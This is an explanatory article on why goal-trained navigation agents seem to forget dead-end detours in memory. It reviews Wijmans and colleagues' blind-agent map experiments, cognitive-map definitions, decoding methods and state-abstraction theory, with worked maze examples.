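# Task-dependence of learned spatial representations: why agents forget detours irrelevant to their goal

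## Maps, goals and memory: what a reader needs to know first

In the study of navigation, task-dependence is the degree to which a navigator's memory of a place varies with what the navigator had to do there. Researchers have long studied it in rats and people, and more recently in artificial agents, which are programs that learn to move through simulated buildings. In one respect it is easier to study in agents, because an experimenter can stop the program at any moment and copy its whole memory as a list of numbers.

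An agent looking for a goal in a building it has never entered may wander into a dead end and come back out before it arrives. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, tried to reconstruct such journeys from the agent's memory, and the dead ends came out less accurately than the rest of the path. The agent's reward depended only on getting to the goal, and nobody had trained it to forget anything. They suggest that the memory preserves what matters for reaching the goal and discards the rest. That may be right, but it is harder to establish than it looks, partly because "map", "goal", "forget" and even "detour" each have more than one meaning.

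In a hypothetical flat, a long hall runs from the front door to the kitchen, with a box room on the left that has only one door. An agent that can't see starts at the front door and is told that its goal is twelve metres ahead and two to the right, which is in the kitchen. It goes down the hall, strays into the box room, follows the walls round, comes back out, and reaches the kitchen. Its path inside the box room is an excursion, which Wijmans and colleagues define as a part of the path that roughly forms a loop.

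The detour that fades from an artificial agent's memory is a side trip that turned out to lead nowhere. Researchers who study animal behaviour use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for the route an animal has to take when something blocks the direct path to a visible goal. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017) reviews at least 127 studies of such detours. In one of the earliest, a dog could see its owner through a window but had to use the door of the house to get there. If a glass partition had closed off the hall and forced the agent to go round through a living room, that would be a detour in the animal researchers' sense. A side trip that did not bring the agent closer to its goal may still have taught it that the box room has no other way out.

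### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. It is not told which action is correct. It tries actions and receives rewards, often after a delay, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

Wijmans and colleagues give their agent one point for each metre by which it shortens the remaining walk to the goal, and subtract one for each metre by which it lengthens it. They also subtract 0.001 for every step and add 2.5 for stopping at the right place. In the flat, the agent loses three points by going three metres into the box room and regains them by coming out. It loses a further 0.04 if it takes forty steps in there. Delay also reduces the total, since training counts a reward for slightly less the later it arrives. The agent therefore has some reason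 to avoid dead ends, but no term in the reward concerns memory. The agent comes to remember or forget things either because doing so helped it collect points for walking, or because training favoured neither.

Information is goal-relevant if it would change the agent's best action, or the reward it can expect, on the task it trains for. Once the agent is back in the hall, the fact that the box room is a dead end is goal-relevant, because without it the agent might go back in. The exact path it took around the four walls is not goal-relevant. An agent could therefore lose the details of an excursion but keep the goal-relevant information, which a test for the details would not detect.

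### The hidden state

An agent that reacted only to its present input would have no way of using what happened in the box room once it had left. To carry anything forward it needs a memory, and the usual way to supply one is a recurrent network. This is a neural network that feeds part of its own output back to itself. At each step it takes in the current observation, *o*, together with a list of numbers left over from the step before, *h*, and computes a new list:

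*h*(now) = *F*( *o*(now), *h*(one step ago) )

The list is the hidden state. In the agent that Wijmans and colleagues built, it has 3,072 entries. It starts each episode (one attempt at the task) blank, and the agent rewrites it at every step. The settings of the function *F* are the network's weights, which were learned by training on hundreds of buildings and stay fixed when the agent enters a new one. The weights hold what the agent has learned about buildings in general, such as that halls tend to lead somewhere. Because they don't change, anything it has learned about this flat in particular must be in the hidden state.

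The designers did not reserve an entry in the hidden state for the box room or any other room. If the hidden state holds a trace of the box room, that trace is spread across the list in a code that training produced, and a person could not recognize it by looking at the 3,072 numbers.

### Decoders

Researchers therefore train a second model to read the agent's memory. This model is usually called a probe or a probing classifier, but "decoder" is less confusing here because Wijmans and colleagues also use "probe" for a second agent that navigates with the first one's memory. To train a decoder for past positions, researchers freeze the trained agent, send it through many buildings, and record its hidden state and true position at each moment. The decoder then learns to predict, from a hidden state, the displacement between the agent's current position and its position at an earlier time,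 for instance 32 steps ago. Researchers test the decoder in buildings that neither it nor the agent has encountered before. The decoder sends nothing back to the agent, so reading the memory does not alter it.

Wijmans and colleagues score each guess by relative error, which is the distance between the guessed and true past positions divided by the distance between the true past position and the agent's current one. Suppose the agent has just left the box room, and 32 steps ago it was inside, two metres from where it is now. A guess that misses by half a metre has a relative error of 0.25. If the agent had instead spent those 32 steps walking straight down the hall at a quarter of a metre a step, it would be eight metres from its earlier position, and the same miss would score about 0.06. Loops bring an agent back near where it has been, so this measure tends to make them look worse remembered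 even when the miss in metres is identical. A higher relative error on loops is therefore weak evidence by itself, but this does not refute the finding that agents forget detours. Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder that marks visited places on a floor plan, without dividing by distance, and in the example they show, the excursion is fainter there too.

A decoder's score depends on the decoder and its training data as well as on the network. A poor score therefore doesn't establish that the information is absent, since a more powerful decoder might find what a simple one missed. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method in language research, Belinkov (2021) observes that many authors have nonetheless taken poor scores to mean that the information is absent, or at least not usable. A good score doesn't establish that the agent uses the information, because the decoder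 and the agent learn separately, and the agent may make no use of what the decoder finds. Although the tools have since improved, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still treats decodability as correlational evidence, weaker than evidence about what the network computes with.

### Here, there, left and right

An agent can record where the box room is in two ways. An egocentric description depends on the position and heading of the agent's body. For example, "on the left" is true as the agent walks towards the kitchen and false as it walks back. An allocentric description is relative to the surroundings or to some fixed origin, so "four metres in from the front door, on the west side" stays true whichever way the agent is facing. O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) illustrate the difference with two balls on a billiard table. If you walk round to the other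 side, the red ball that was to the left of the blue one is now to its right, although neither ball has moved on the table.

A moving body can convert one kind of description into the other by path integration, which means adding up its own movements. For example, adding up two metres forward, a quarter turn left and one metre forward gives a position relative to the starting point, without any landmarks. In animals and real robots, small errors in each movement accumulate and the estimate drifts. The blind agent doesn't have to do path integration, because its simulator computes its position and heading without noise and supplies them at every step. The agent therefore doesn't need memory to know where it is, though it would need memory to know where it has been and what it ran into there.

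### What counts as a map

The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the idea of a cognitive map in the 1940s to explain how rats behave in mazes. He used the term broadly for an internal representation of how places and paths are related, which can guide the animal when its familiar route no longer works. These maps could vary in width. A narrow "strip map" amounts to a single path from the start to the food, while a comprehensive map covers enough of the surroundings for an animal to choose a suitable route from a different starting point. In a flat, for example, an agent that has learned only the strip "down the hall and into the kitchen" would be lost if it started in the living room.

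John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel called Tolman's use of the cognitive map idea "rather loose and ill-defined" and proposed a more precise version. In their theory, a map is a set of place representations joined by rules that give the distances and directions between them. The animal builds the map by exploring and can then travel from one place to another by any available route. They contrasted this with route strategies, which can look just as competent to an observer. An animal using one heads for a cue ("go to the light") or makes a fixed movement at a given point ("turn right 90° at the corner"). They located the map in the hippocampus, where neurons now known as place cells fire when a rat is in a particular part of its surroundings.

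Wijmans and colleagues summarise this stricter sense as two demands. The navigator must be able to reach a goal from any starting place without being told what that place is, and it must do so using place cells and grid cells. Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points across an area, are a later addition to the definition; they were discovered in 2005, in a region next to the hippocampus. Wijmans and colleagues say that their own results do not meet this definition. By "map" they mean a spatial representation that supports intelligent behaviour such as taking shortcuts, and they make no claim about how the network stores it. This is close to Tolman's sense, and it is the sense to assume when machine-learning papers report that an agent has built a map.

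Usage varies, however. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), a study of foraging agents, uses "cognitive maps" only for representations that go beyond encoding the current position and support looking back, planning ahead and flexible choice. It describes its own agents as not yet using structured maps. Other researchers do look for place cells. In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025) trained an agent to navigate a maze by sight and found that individual units came to respond at particular locations, much as place cells do. This finding is relevant to the requirement about mechanism, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent could navigate between any two places.

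Biologists also disagree about what counts as a cognitive map. The 1996 review *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps* groups Tolman with O'Keefe and Nadel, since all three expect a map to make new shortcuts possible, and contrasts them with Randy Gallistel, who counts any representation of space as a map. Wijmans and colleagues instead group Tolman with Gallistel, as holding the more permissive view. Delmore argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that reading Tolman's 1948 article in light of later psychology badly distorts it, which may partly explain the disagreement. The 1996 review also concluded that no animal had been conclusively shown to have a map that makes new shortcuts possible, because a simpler explanation was always available. According to Dhein (2023), the hypothesis has since gained broad support in research on mammals.

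### One sentence, three claims

The claim that an agent's map leaves out what the agent does not need for its goal contains three findings, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for the others.

Reaching the goal does not show that an agent's memory holds a map. The agent in the flat might have got to the kitchen with a rule such as "follow the wall until the goal is close", plus a few remembered turns. Kabadayi and colleagues discuss an experiment in which robots registered a goal behind a barrier, turned away from it, and had to choose among four opaque compartments, two of which led round to the goal. Of 24 robots, 22 chose correctly, about as well as chicks in the same set-up, although they had no preprogrammed map or other internal record of where the goal was. Better evidence of a map would be a route that the agent never walked but could find from memory, or a floor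 plan that a decoder can draw from the agent's hidden state.

Another claim is that the map is selective. Every memory of fixed size loses something, so if the box room is hazy only because the agent was there a long time ago, that is ordinary fading. The map is selective if the box room is hazier than a part of the hall the agent saw equally long ago, after allowing for distance. An agent could also be selective without a map, by keeping a list of turns with the wrong ones struck out, or have a map that isn't selective, such as a complete floor plan. "Forgets" is stronger than the measurements strictly support, since they show a difference of degree.

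The hardest claim to establish is that the goal causes the forgetting. "Goal" can mean the destination in a given episode, such as the spot in the kitchen, or the objective that shaped the weights throughout training. Either might determine what the hidden state keeps. But the dead-end finding comes from comparing one part of a path with another in agents that all trained for the same task, so the comparison does not vary the goal. The same pattern could come from how this sort of network handles paths that double back, whatever its training task.

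Training also does not necessarily remove information that is useless for the task. Belinkov describes an experiment, carried out with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy, in which a network learned a language task from examples that all had the same value for some property of the sentence. The property could not help with the task, yet a decoder could still learn to predict it from the network's internal representations. To show that the goal makes the difference, an experimenter would have to train one agent only to reach the kitchen and another to reach the kitchen and then fetch a suitcase from the box room, lead both along the same path, and test whether the box room is clearer in the second agent's memory.

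## A blind agent that builds a map

Wijmans and colleagues did not run that comparison. Their main question was the earlier one of whether an agent trained only to reach goals builds a map at all. This is hard to settle in animals, which may find their way by landmarks, the stars or smell. They ruled out such explanations by building an agent that can't see, hear, smell or touch anything. The paper won one of four outstanding paper awards at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations, according to *Like Humans and Animals, AI Agents Find Their Way Through Memory*, a news article from Georgia Tech, where Erik Wijmans took his doctorate.

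### The agent and its training

The task is PointGoal navigation. The agent starts in a building it has never entered, receives the goal as a displacement from its starting point, and has to get there without a map. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) called the task trivial in an empty space but too hard for the systems of the time in a cluttered, unexplored one.

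The agent's body is a cylinder 20 centimetres across and 1.5 metres tall, and it moves through 3D scans of real houses. At each step it chooses one of four actions: go forward 25 centimetres, turn left 10°, turn right 10°, or stop. It has at most 2,000 steps and succeeds only if it chooses "stop" within 20 centimetres of the goal. Anderson and colleagues had recommended such a stop action because an agent that merely passes over the goal has not shown that it can tell when it has arrived.

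At every step, the network receives the goal's position, the agent's position and heading, and the agent's last action. Both positions are relative to the agent's starting point, and the agent's position and heading come from egomotion, its sense of its own movement. The network also receives the agent's distance to the goal, capped at half a metre, because without this input the agent did not learn to stop reliably. The network receives no information about walls.

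These inputs go into an LSTM ("long short-term memory"), a common type of recurrent network with learned gates that control how much old memory it keeps and how much new information it adds. This one has three layers of 512 units. Each layer carries two lists of 512 numbers from one step to the next, so the hidden state has 3,072 entries. The network has no built-in grid or other spatial structure for storing a map.

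The agent trained in 483 buildings, 411 from a collection of scans called Gibson and 72 from another called Matterport3D, for about two billion steps. The training method comes from Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, and divides the work among many graphics processors. It also limits how far a single update can change the agent's behaviour. Written as a formula, the reward at each step is

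*r* = 2.5 × success, if the agent chooses "stop"

*r* = −Δ*d* − 0.001, for any other action

Here "success" is 1 if the agent has stopped close enough to the goal and 0 otherwise. The length of the shortest walkable route from the agent to the goal is *d*, and Δ*d* is the change in that length, which is negative when the route gets shorter. Because the route goes round walls, an agent that walks straight towards its goal can lose points if a wall lies in between. The reward therefore carries some information about the layout of the training buildings. But training uses it only to adjust the weights. The network never receives the reward as an input, and there is no reward in the test buildings.

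As in the box room, the agent regains on the way back whatever it loses through Δ*d* on a loop, and the penalty per step is tiny. Most of the pressure to avoid wandering comes from discounting. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by 0.99, so after a hundred-step loop all later rewards are worth only 37% of what they would have been.

### How well it finds its way

Wijmans and colleagues tested the agent in 18 Matterport3D buildings that were new to it, 56 times in each. The shortest routes ranged from about 1 to 30 metres, and every one was at least 10% longer than the straight line to the goal. The agent succeeded in 95.1% of the episodes. *Habitat* (2019), which introduced the simulator, reported success rates on the Matterport3D test episodes of only 12% for a simple rule of heading for the goal and 35% for a blind agent trained for 75 million steps. Wijmans told Georgia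 Tech that his first instinct on seeing the new results was that "we had done something wrong in our experimental design".

A success rate ignores the length of the path, so researchers also report SPL, or success weighted by path length. Anderson and colleagues defined it for a single episode as

SPL = *S* × *l* / max(*p*, *l*)

where *S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *l* is the length of the shortest route, and *p* is the length of the path the agent took. The overall score is the average over all episodes. Suppose that the shortest route from the front door of the flat to the kitchen is 13 metres, and that the agent walks 20 because it strays into the box room. It scores 13/20, or 0.65. If it had walked the shortest route it would have scored 1, and if it had stopped in the wrong room it would have scored 0.

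The formula in the blind-agent paper has "min" in place of "max", which must be a misprint. With "min", the denominator in the example would be 13, and the agent would score 1 for any successful walk, however long. The average SPL could then never be lower than the success rate, but Wijmans and colleagues report an SPL of 62.9 and a success rate of 95.1, both on a scale of 0 to 100. The version with "max" remains standard, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) uses it.

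Excluding failures, the agent's average score is about 66, equivalent to walking 50% farther than necessary. Anderson and colleagues had expected 50 to be a good score in complex buildings that an agent had not seen before. For comparison, Wijmans and colleagues cite an agent with a depth camera that scored 83 with about the same success rate. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that SPL does not penalise turning on the spot. It also notes that short routes leave less room for error than long ones, so scores from test sets with different route lengths are not comparable.

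Wijmans and colleagues also compared their agent with a "Bug" algorithm, a type of motion planner from the 1980s that senses only its own position, as the agent does. It heads for the goal until it hits a wall, then follows the wall until it gets round. They gave their Bug an oracle that always told it whether turning left or right was better. It reached the goal every time, but its SPL was only 46. The agent took more efficient routes without an oracle, so it must be doing something better than following each wall it meets. This need not involve a map of the building, because the agent may have learned from practising in 483 houses which way round a wall is usually better.

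### Walls and bumps

The agent spends most of its time near walls, even though its training favours quick routes. Wijmans and colleagues suggest this is because it can find obstacles only by bumping into them and because every building is new to it. Even the training buildings are effectively new, since the agent measures everything from a starting point and heading that change with each episode, and it cannot recognise where it is.

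To test the second reason, they trained agents with the same network, each in only one of three buildings, using coordinates fixed to the building. These agents memorised the shortest routes, with an SPL of 99, and did not follow walls. In a new building, their success rate was 0%. Such an agent's knowledge of its building is stored in its weights, whereas the ordinary agent has to learn about each new place as it goes.

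Collisions are the agent's only direct evidence of where the walls are, but it has no sensor for them. It could infer a collision whenever it tries to go forward and its position changes less than it should. Wijmans and colleagues trained a simple decoder, which takes a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state, to tell whether the agent's last action had ended in a collision. The decoder was right 98% of the time, which suggests that the agent keeps a record of its last collision, though this is far less than a map. When they penalised the decoder for using many entries, it reached 96% with only ten of the 3,072. They compare this with the 50% that random guessing would achieve, although always giving the more common answer might do better. When they plotted the values of those ten entries, the points fell into four clusters: one for collisions, one for unobstructed forward moves,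 and two for turns.

### How far back the memory reaches

To build a map, the agent must remember old collisions as well as recent ones. To test how far back its memory goes, Wijmans and colleagues reset its hidden state at every step and rebuilt it from only the last *k* observations. With *k* = 1, the agent almost never reached the goal, although it still received its own position and the goal's. Its performance kept improving until *k* was about 1,000, half the maximum episode length. The agent travels 89 metres in 1,000 steps, on average.

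They acknowledge a weakness in this test. The network had trained with a memory that went back to the start of the episode, so cutting the memory short put it in an unfamiliar situation. If it then does badly, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliarity itself. The score at *k* = 1 probably reflects some of both, since the rule of heading for the goal in *Habitat* needs no memory and still succeeded in 12% of episodes.

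Wijmans and colleagues therefore trained more agents with limited memory from the start. These did better than the original agent at the same limit, but even with 256 steps of memory, the most the team could train, they did not match an agent with unlimited memory. Some of that gap may be a side effect of the training method, which effectively increases the batch size of each update. It is fairly safe to conclude that the agent uses information from hundreds of steps back. The evidence for 1,000 steps is weaker than Wijmans suggested when he told Georgia Tech that agents "tend to remember at least the past thousand interactions".

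Other navigation tasks also require memory. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), simulated drones must keep clear of intruding aircraft. An agent with an LSTM exceeded a threshold at every level of difficulty, while an agent without memory fell short of it. For the foraging agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, a decoder could recover positions from up to 50 to 100 steps earlier.

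### The memory transplant

A long memory could hold things other than a map, so a better test is whether the agent can use it to take a route it has not walked. Wijmans and colleagues modeled their test on an experiment that Emil Menzel published in 1973. Menzel worked with a small group of young chimpanzees in a one-acre enclosure. A person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shortcuts instead of retracing the person's steps, and so collected the food faster.

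The chimpanzee learned the locations on one path and used them on another. In the version for artificial agents, two agents make the two journeys, and the experimenters pass the memory from one to the other:

1. The blind agent travels from a start, S, to a goal, T, in an unfamiliar building.
2. The experimenters copy its hidden state at the end of the journey.
3. They place a second blind agent, the probe agent, at S, with the heading that the first agent had when it finished. The probe agent has the same senses and the same kind of network, but its own weights. Its hidden state starts as the copy instead of as a blank.
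4. The probe agent travels to T.

The probe agent trains on many such handovers, with the same reward as the first agent, so it can learn to use the memories it receives. Its training does not change the first agent, which was never rewarded for storing information for a successor. Both agents are tested in buildings that are new to them, so any information the probe agent has about a building before its first step must come from the copied hidden state.

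The probe agent achieved an SPL of 85.0, compared with 62.9 for the first agent. Wijmans and colleagues emphasize this result and note that the best sighted agents score about 84. But the 22-point rise overstates what the memory contributed, because the two agents did not face quite the same test. If the first agent fails to reach T, the probe agent's task is undefined, so the experimenters drop the episode. On the remaining episodes, the first agent scores about 66. The probe agent was also trained separately and starts out facing a different direction.

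Two control groups share these differences, so they make the fair comparison. Probe agents in the first group start with a blank hidden state. Those in the second start with the hidden state of an untrained network, with random weights, that the experimenters have led along the first agent's path. This tests whether any LSTM would pick up a useful record just by going through the building. The second group did no better than the first. Probe agents with the trained agent's memory beat both groups by 13 points of SPL and 4 points of success.

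The controls must therefore have scored about 72, so about 9 of the 22 points had nothing to do with the memory's contents. The other 13 are the better estimate of how much the memory's contents helped. That is still a large effect, closing nearly half the gap between the controls and a perfect score.

The memory might produce this gain without being a map if it were only a tidied list of moves from S to T. To test whether it also helped in the opposite direction, Wijmans and colleagues trained probe agents to go from T back to S. They did as well as on the outward journey, within the margin of error. A list of positions would help in both directions, but a list of moves such as "forward, left, forward" would be little help on the way back unless the probe agent could reverse it.

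A route through places the first agent never visited would be harder to explain. In episodes where the first agent's SPL was below average, the probe agent's average distance from the nearest point on the first agent's path was 0.32 metres on the outward journey and 0.55 metres on the return. The paper concludes that the memory contains "anticipatory inferences" about ground the first agent has not crossed. For example, if the first agent walked along two sides of a room, the probe agent might cut diagonally across it.

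This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the return journey. A distance of 0.32 metres is little more than one forward step, and any two walks through the same rooms would differ somewhat. To cut a corner, an agent may also only need to head for the goal and know from experience of houses that the middle of a room is usually clear. The distances are still some evidence because the probe agents also took more efficient routes than the controls.

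The probe agents also saved distance by skipping excursions. To measure this, Wijmans and colleagues took the average distance from points on the first agent's path to the probe agent's path, and subtracted the average distance from points on the probe agent's path to the first agent's. The difference is large when the first agent made an excursion that the probe agent skipped. On the outward journey, it was 0.52 with the trained agent's memory, 0.23 with the untrained network's and 0.21 with a blank memory.

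In another experiment, the probe agent no longer received its position and heading, so it had to work from the copied memory and its own previous actions. This experiment used a different reward, partly because the agent otherwise had trouble learning to turn round. The agent could still often complete journeys of up to 5 metres, so the memory can guide an agent over short distances without position input. Returning was easier, since turning round and walking forward already made progress.

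### A floor plan from the hidden state

The other main test for a map uses a decoder instead of a second agent, so the result does not depend on how well a second agent can walk. Wijmans and colleagues trained the decoder to turn the blind agent's final hidden state into an occupancy map, a top-down grid that marks where an agent can walk. The grid is 96 by 96 cells, and the decoder fills in only the cells within 2.5 metres of somewhere the blind agent has been.

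The score is the number of cells marked on both the decoded map and the true one, divided by the number marked on at least one of them. If 100 cells are walkable and the decoder marks 100, of which 49 are right, the two maps together mark 151 cells and the score is 49/151, or about 32%. Maps decoded from the trained agent's memory scored 32.5% on average. Those decoded from an untrained network's memory averaged 12.5%, which in this example would mean about 22 correct cells. The trained agent's maps are rough, but much better than the untrained network's.

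Some of the plan comes from the decoder rather than the agent's memory. When an agent had travelled close to one wall, the decoder often drew another wall parallel to it, as if the agent had been in a corridor. The decoder had trained on many other houses, so it could fill in what such places usually look like. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the predictions about unvisited places depend on these regularities, and call the agent's memory "necessary but not sufficient".

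The control gives a rough idea of how much the regularities contribute. The decoder for the untrained network could learn from the same sort of houses, and it scored 12.5%. But the other 20 points don't all come from the memory alone, because a decoder can make better use of the regularities when it also has information about where the agent has been. If a memory held only the agent's path and its bumps, a decoder might still produce a fair floor plan by filling in the rest from what houses usually look like.

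Regular layouts also help an agent to navigate. In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans and colleagues had already trained a blind agent to see how far such regularities could explain the success of their sighted agents. In the Gibson validation buildings it succeeded 97.3% of the time, with an SPL of 72.9, but most of those journeys were short. On journeys of 20 to 25 metres its SPL was only about 30, against 95 for an agent with a depth camera. They concluded that regular layouts partly explain good performance over short distances. The same team later used a blind agent to show that agents build maps. The transplant separates map-building from knowledge of houses better than the navigation scores do, because the control probe agents also trained in houses and still did worse.

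### What sort of map

The transplant and the floor plans support the claim that the agent builds a map, in the loose sense that Wijmans and colleagues adopt. Their experiments do not test how comprehensive that map is, because the probe agents travelled only between S and T, the two ends of the first agent's journey. If the first agent had passed a bathroom on its way to the kitchen, a comprehensive map would also let its successor go from the bathroom to the living room. In the main experiment, the simulator also told the probe agents where they were, which O'Keefe and Nadel's definition does not allow.

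The authors also acknowledge that they don't fully know how the network builds its map or what else it stores, and they leave open whether it develops anything like grid cells. The agent moves without error on the floors of ordinary houses, and its memory lasts for one short episode. The authors say it is unclear whether the results would carry over to a drone in a large forest.

The results still suggest that mapping may be a natural solution to navigation, one that evolution and machine learning reached separately. Wijmans made a stronger claim to Georgia Tech: "Mammals build maps, insects build maps, and now AI agents build maps." But the paper notes that whether insects build maps is controversial, and it reports finding no convincing evidence of such a map in a sighted agent. The experiments also used one kind of network trained on one task in houses, which is limited evidence for a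 general rule.

It is also uncertain how the probe agents came to skip the excursions. If the memory held a full map, including dead ends, they could have learned to pick out the direct route. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that part of the effect arose because the first agent had already forgotten its excursions, so the probe agent received little trace of them to follow. To that extent, the shortcuts are evidence that the excursions were missing from the memory rather than that the probe agent planned on a map.

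## Why training for a goal can leave the rest out

If the blind agent had forgotten its excursions before the probe agent took over, its training must at least have allowed this. At every step, the agent's network outputs a probability for each of the four actions and a value, which is an estimate of the discounted reward still to come. The training method uses the value to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Training can trace an error back through earlier steps and change what the network stored in its hidden state long before, but only if storing something different would have changed a later action or value.

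Suppose the agent went round the box room clockwise. If it would have acted the same way and expected the same reward after going anticlockwise, remembering the direction would not help it choose actions or predict reward. An auxiliary objective, such as predicting past positions, would favour remembering the direction, but the blind agent learned from reward alone.

### Which histories a memory can merge

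An agent's history is everything it has sensed and done in the episode. If two histories lead to the same hidden state, the memory has merged them, and the agent can't tell them apart afterwards. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, classified mergers by what they preserve. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of acting step by step for reward. Their theory covers agents that observe the full state of their surroundings. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, extended it to agents that must rely on their history.

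At the best-action level, two histories can merge if the same action is best after both. At the action-value level, they can merge only if every action has the same value after both. The value of an action here is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then behaves as well as possible. At the model level, every action must also lead to the same expected reward and the same chances of what comes next. For two histories *h*₁ and *h*₂, the conditions are:

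- best action: π\*(*h*₁) = π\*(*h*₂)
- action values: *Q*\*(*h*₁, *a*) = *Q*\*(*h*₂, *a*) for every action *a*
- model: the same expected reward, and the same probabilities for the next merged state, for every action *a*

The action values follow from the model, so histories that share a model also share their values. The model therefore keeps at least as much information about the history as the values do. The values, in turn, keep at least as much as the choice of best action, because histories that share all their values have the same best action.

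Choosing the best action can require remembering less than estimating action values, which can in turn require less than predicting everything that might happen. Suppose two histories both leave the agent in the hall of a flat, but in only one has it learned that a table in the kitchen will add four metres to its walk. Its best action is to go forward in both cases, but the value of going forward differs. If the histories instead differ only in whether a wardrobe at the back of the box room is open, the action values are equal, because an agent that takes the best route after its first step from the hall never enters the wardrobe. A model must still distinguish these histories to predict what would happen if the agent tried the wardrobe.

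In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman compared three levels of abstraction in a small grid world with four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Preserving the action values required both coordinates and the colour. Preserving only the best action and its value required both coordinates, and preserving the best action alone required just one. The counter was irrelevant at all three levels.

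The blind agent's outputs correspond most closely to the best action and its value, which is more information than the best action alone but less than the values of all actions. Ni and colleagues place recurrent agents that learn from reward alone at the level of all action values. On either view, learning from reward alone does not require a full model of the environment.

Walsh and colleagues report that Q-learning, a standard method that learns action values by trial and error, can settle on a worse policy when states are merged solely because they share the same best action. A memory that is sufficient for acting may therefore leave out information needed to learn how to act.

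### A maze counted by hand

In a hypothetical maze, an agent knows the layout except for ten cells, each equally likely to be open or blocked. Nine are one-cell-deep niches along the entrance corridor. The corridor ends at a junction, and the tenth cell is the third step along the left branch. If that cell is open, the left branch leads from the junction to the goal in six steps. The right branch is always open but takes 20 steps. The agent always receives its position, but it discovers a blocked cell only by bumping into it.

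When the agent first reaches the junction, it should try the left branch, which takes 6 steps if the tenth cell is open. If that cell is blocked, the agent takes two steps, uses one more bumping into it, takes two steps back and then walks the 20 steps on the right, for a total of 25. The average of 6 and 25 is 15.5, which is less than the 20 steps it takes to go right immediately.

Suppose the agent has tested all nine niches on its way up the corridor, found the left branch blocked, and come back to the junction. A full map of the ten cells takes ten bits, since there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. But to choose its next action, the agent needs only the one bit that records that the left branch is closed. Without it, the agent would go left again. Once the agent is in the right branch, it needs no bits, because the best policy leads there only when the left branch is closed, and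 the best action is to keep going.

The amount the agent needs to remember changes if it has another task after reaching the goal. To return to the start by the shortest route, it needs one bit at the goal to choose between the branches, and remembering which way it came would be enough. To visit a particular niche if it is open, and otherwise stay at the goal, the agent also needs to remember whether that niche is open. If it isn't told which niche to visit until it reaches the goal, it needs to remember whether each of the nine is open.

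| Task | Bits needed on returning to the junction | Bits needed at the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 1 | 0 |
| Reach the goal, then return to the start | 1 | 1 |
| Reach the goal, then visit one particular niche if it is open | 2 | 2 |
| Reach the goal, then visit whichever niche it is assigned there, if that niche is open | 10 | 10 |

In the last task, the agent has to remember the nine niche bits along the whole right branch, although none of them affects its next step there. If it forgets a bit, it can recover it only by going back to look. A memory that merges histories whenever they share the same best action *now* would fail. Two histories can be merged safely only if the agent doesn't need to tell them apart to choose its current action or any later one.

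An agent can need more information to learn values than to choose actions. In the corridor, stepping into an open niche and out again wastes two steps, while bumping into a blocked one wastes only one. If the agent sometimes strays back down the corridor, as it may in training, it needs the niche bits to get these values exactly right, even when its only task is to reach the goal. But the difference is a single step, so training only weakly encourages the agent to learn it.

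None of the counts includes the agent's path. Even the full ten-bit map records only that the left branch is closed, not that the agent took two steps into it.

### Three routes to forgetting

In the simplest task, nothing in the blind agent's hidden state can earn it more reward once it stops at the goal. Yet Wijmans and colleagues decoded a rough floor plan from that final hidden state, and the probe agent used that state to find a more efficient route. An agent can forget information that is irrelevant to its goal, but it doesn't have to, so something else must explain why it forgets some parts of a path more than others.

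An agent may forget a detour because training did not reward the agent for remembering it. The network's weights might then happen to preserve the information for hundreds of steps or lose it within ten.

Training may also favour discarding information that doesn't help the agent reach its goal. The network's hidden state has limited capacity, and a useless fact can take up room that a useful one needs or interfere with how the network reads the useful one. New information may overwrite old. If noise disturbs the hidden state, the network may do better by spreading the important facts over more of the state's entries, leaving less room for the rest. These pressures are weaker when the network has capacity to spare.

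Or the fact may still be there in a form that is hard to read. AIhub's *Memory traces in reinforcement learning* (2025), by Onno Eberhard, describes a simple memory that works like this. At each step the new memory is a weighted average of the old memory and the latest observation:

*z*(now) = λ *z*(one step ago) + (1 − λ) *y*(now)

With the forgetting factor λ at one half, an observation's weight halves at every step, so after 32 steps it is about one ten-billionth. If the observations come from a fixed set of separate symbols, the whole history could still be recovered exactly from the memory, given enough numerical precision. In practice, the 32-bit numbers common in neural networks would round old observations away after about two dozen steps, and a decoder that responds only to larger differences would miss them sooner.

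Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, measured what recurrent networks keep as they learn. In one task, a T-maze, an observation at the start indicates which way to turn at the end of a long corridor. They trained the networks by Q-learning and estimated how many bits of information the hidden state carries about the agent's situation (the mutual information between the two).

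The best policy in the T-maze requires remembering one bit, the direction of the turn. But with a corridor of length 50, the hidden states of the best agents held about 6.5 bits, close to the 6.67 needed to identify both the direction and the agent's exact position. This is probably because Q-learning trains the network to predict values, which depend on how far the agent still has to walk. Lambrechts and colleagues say more generally that action values usually require a richer memory than the best policy does.

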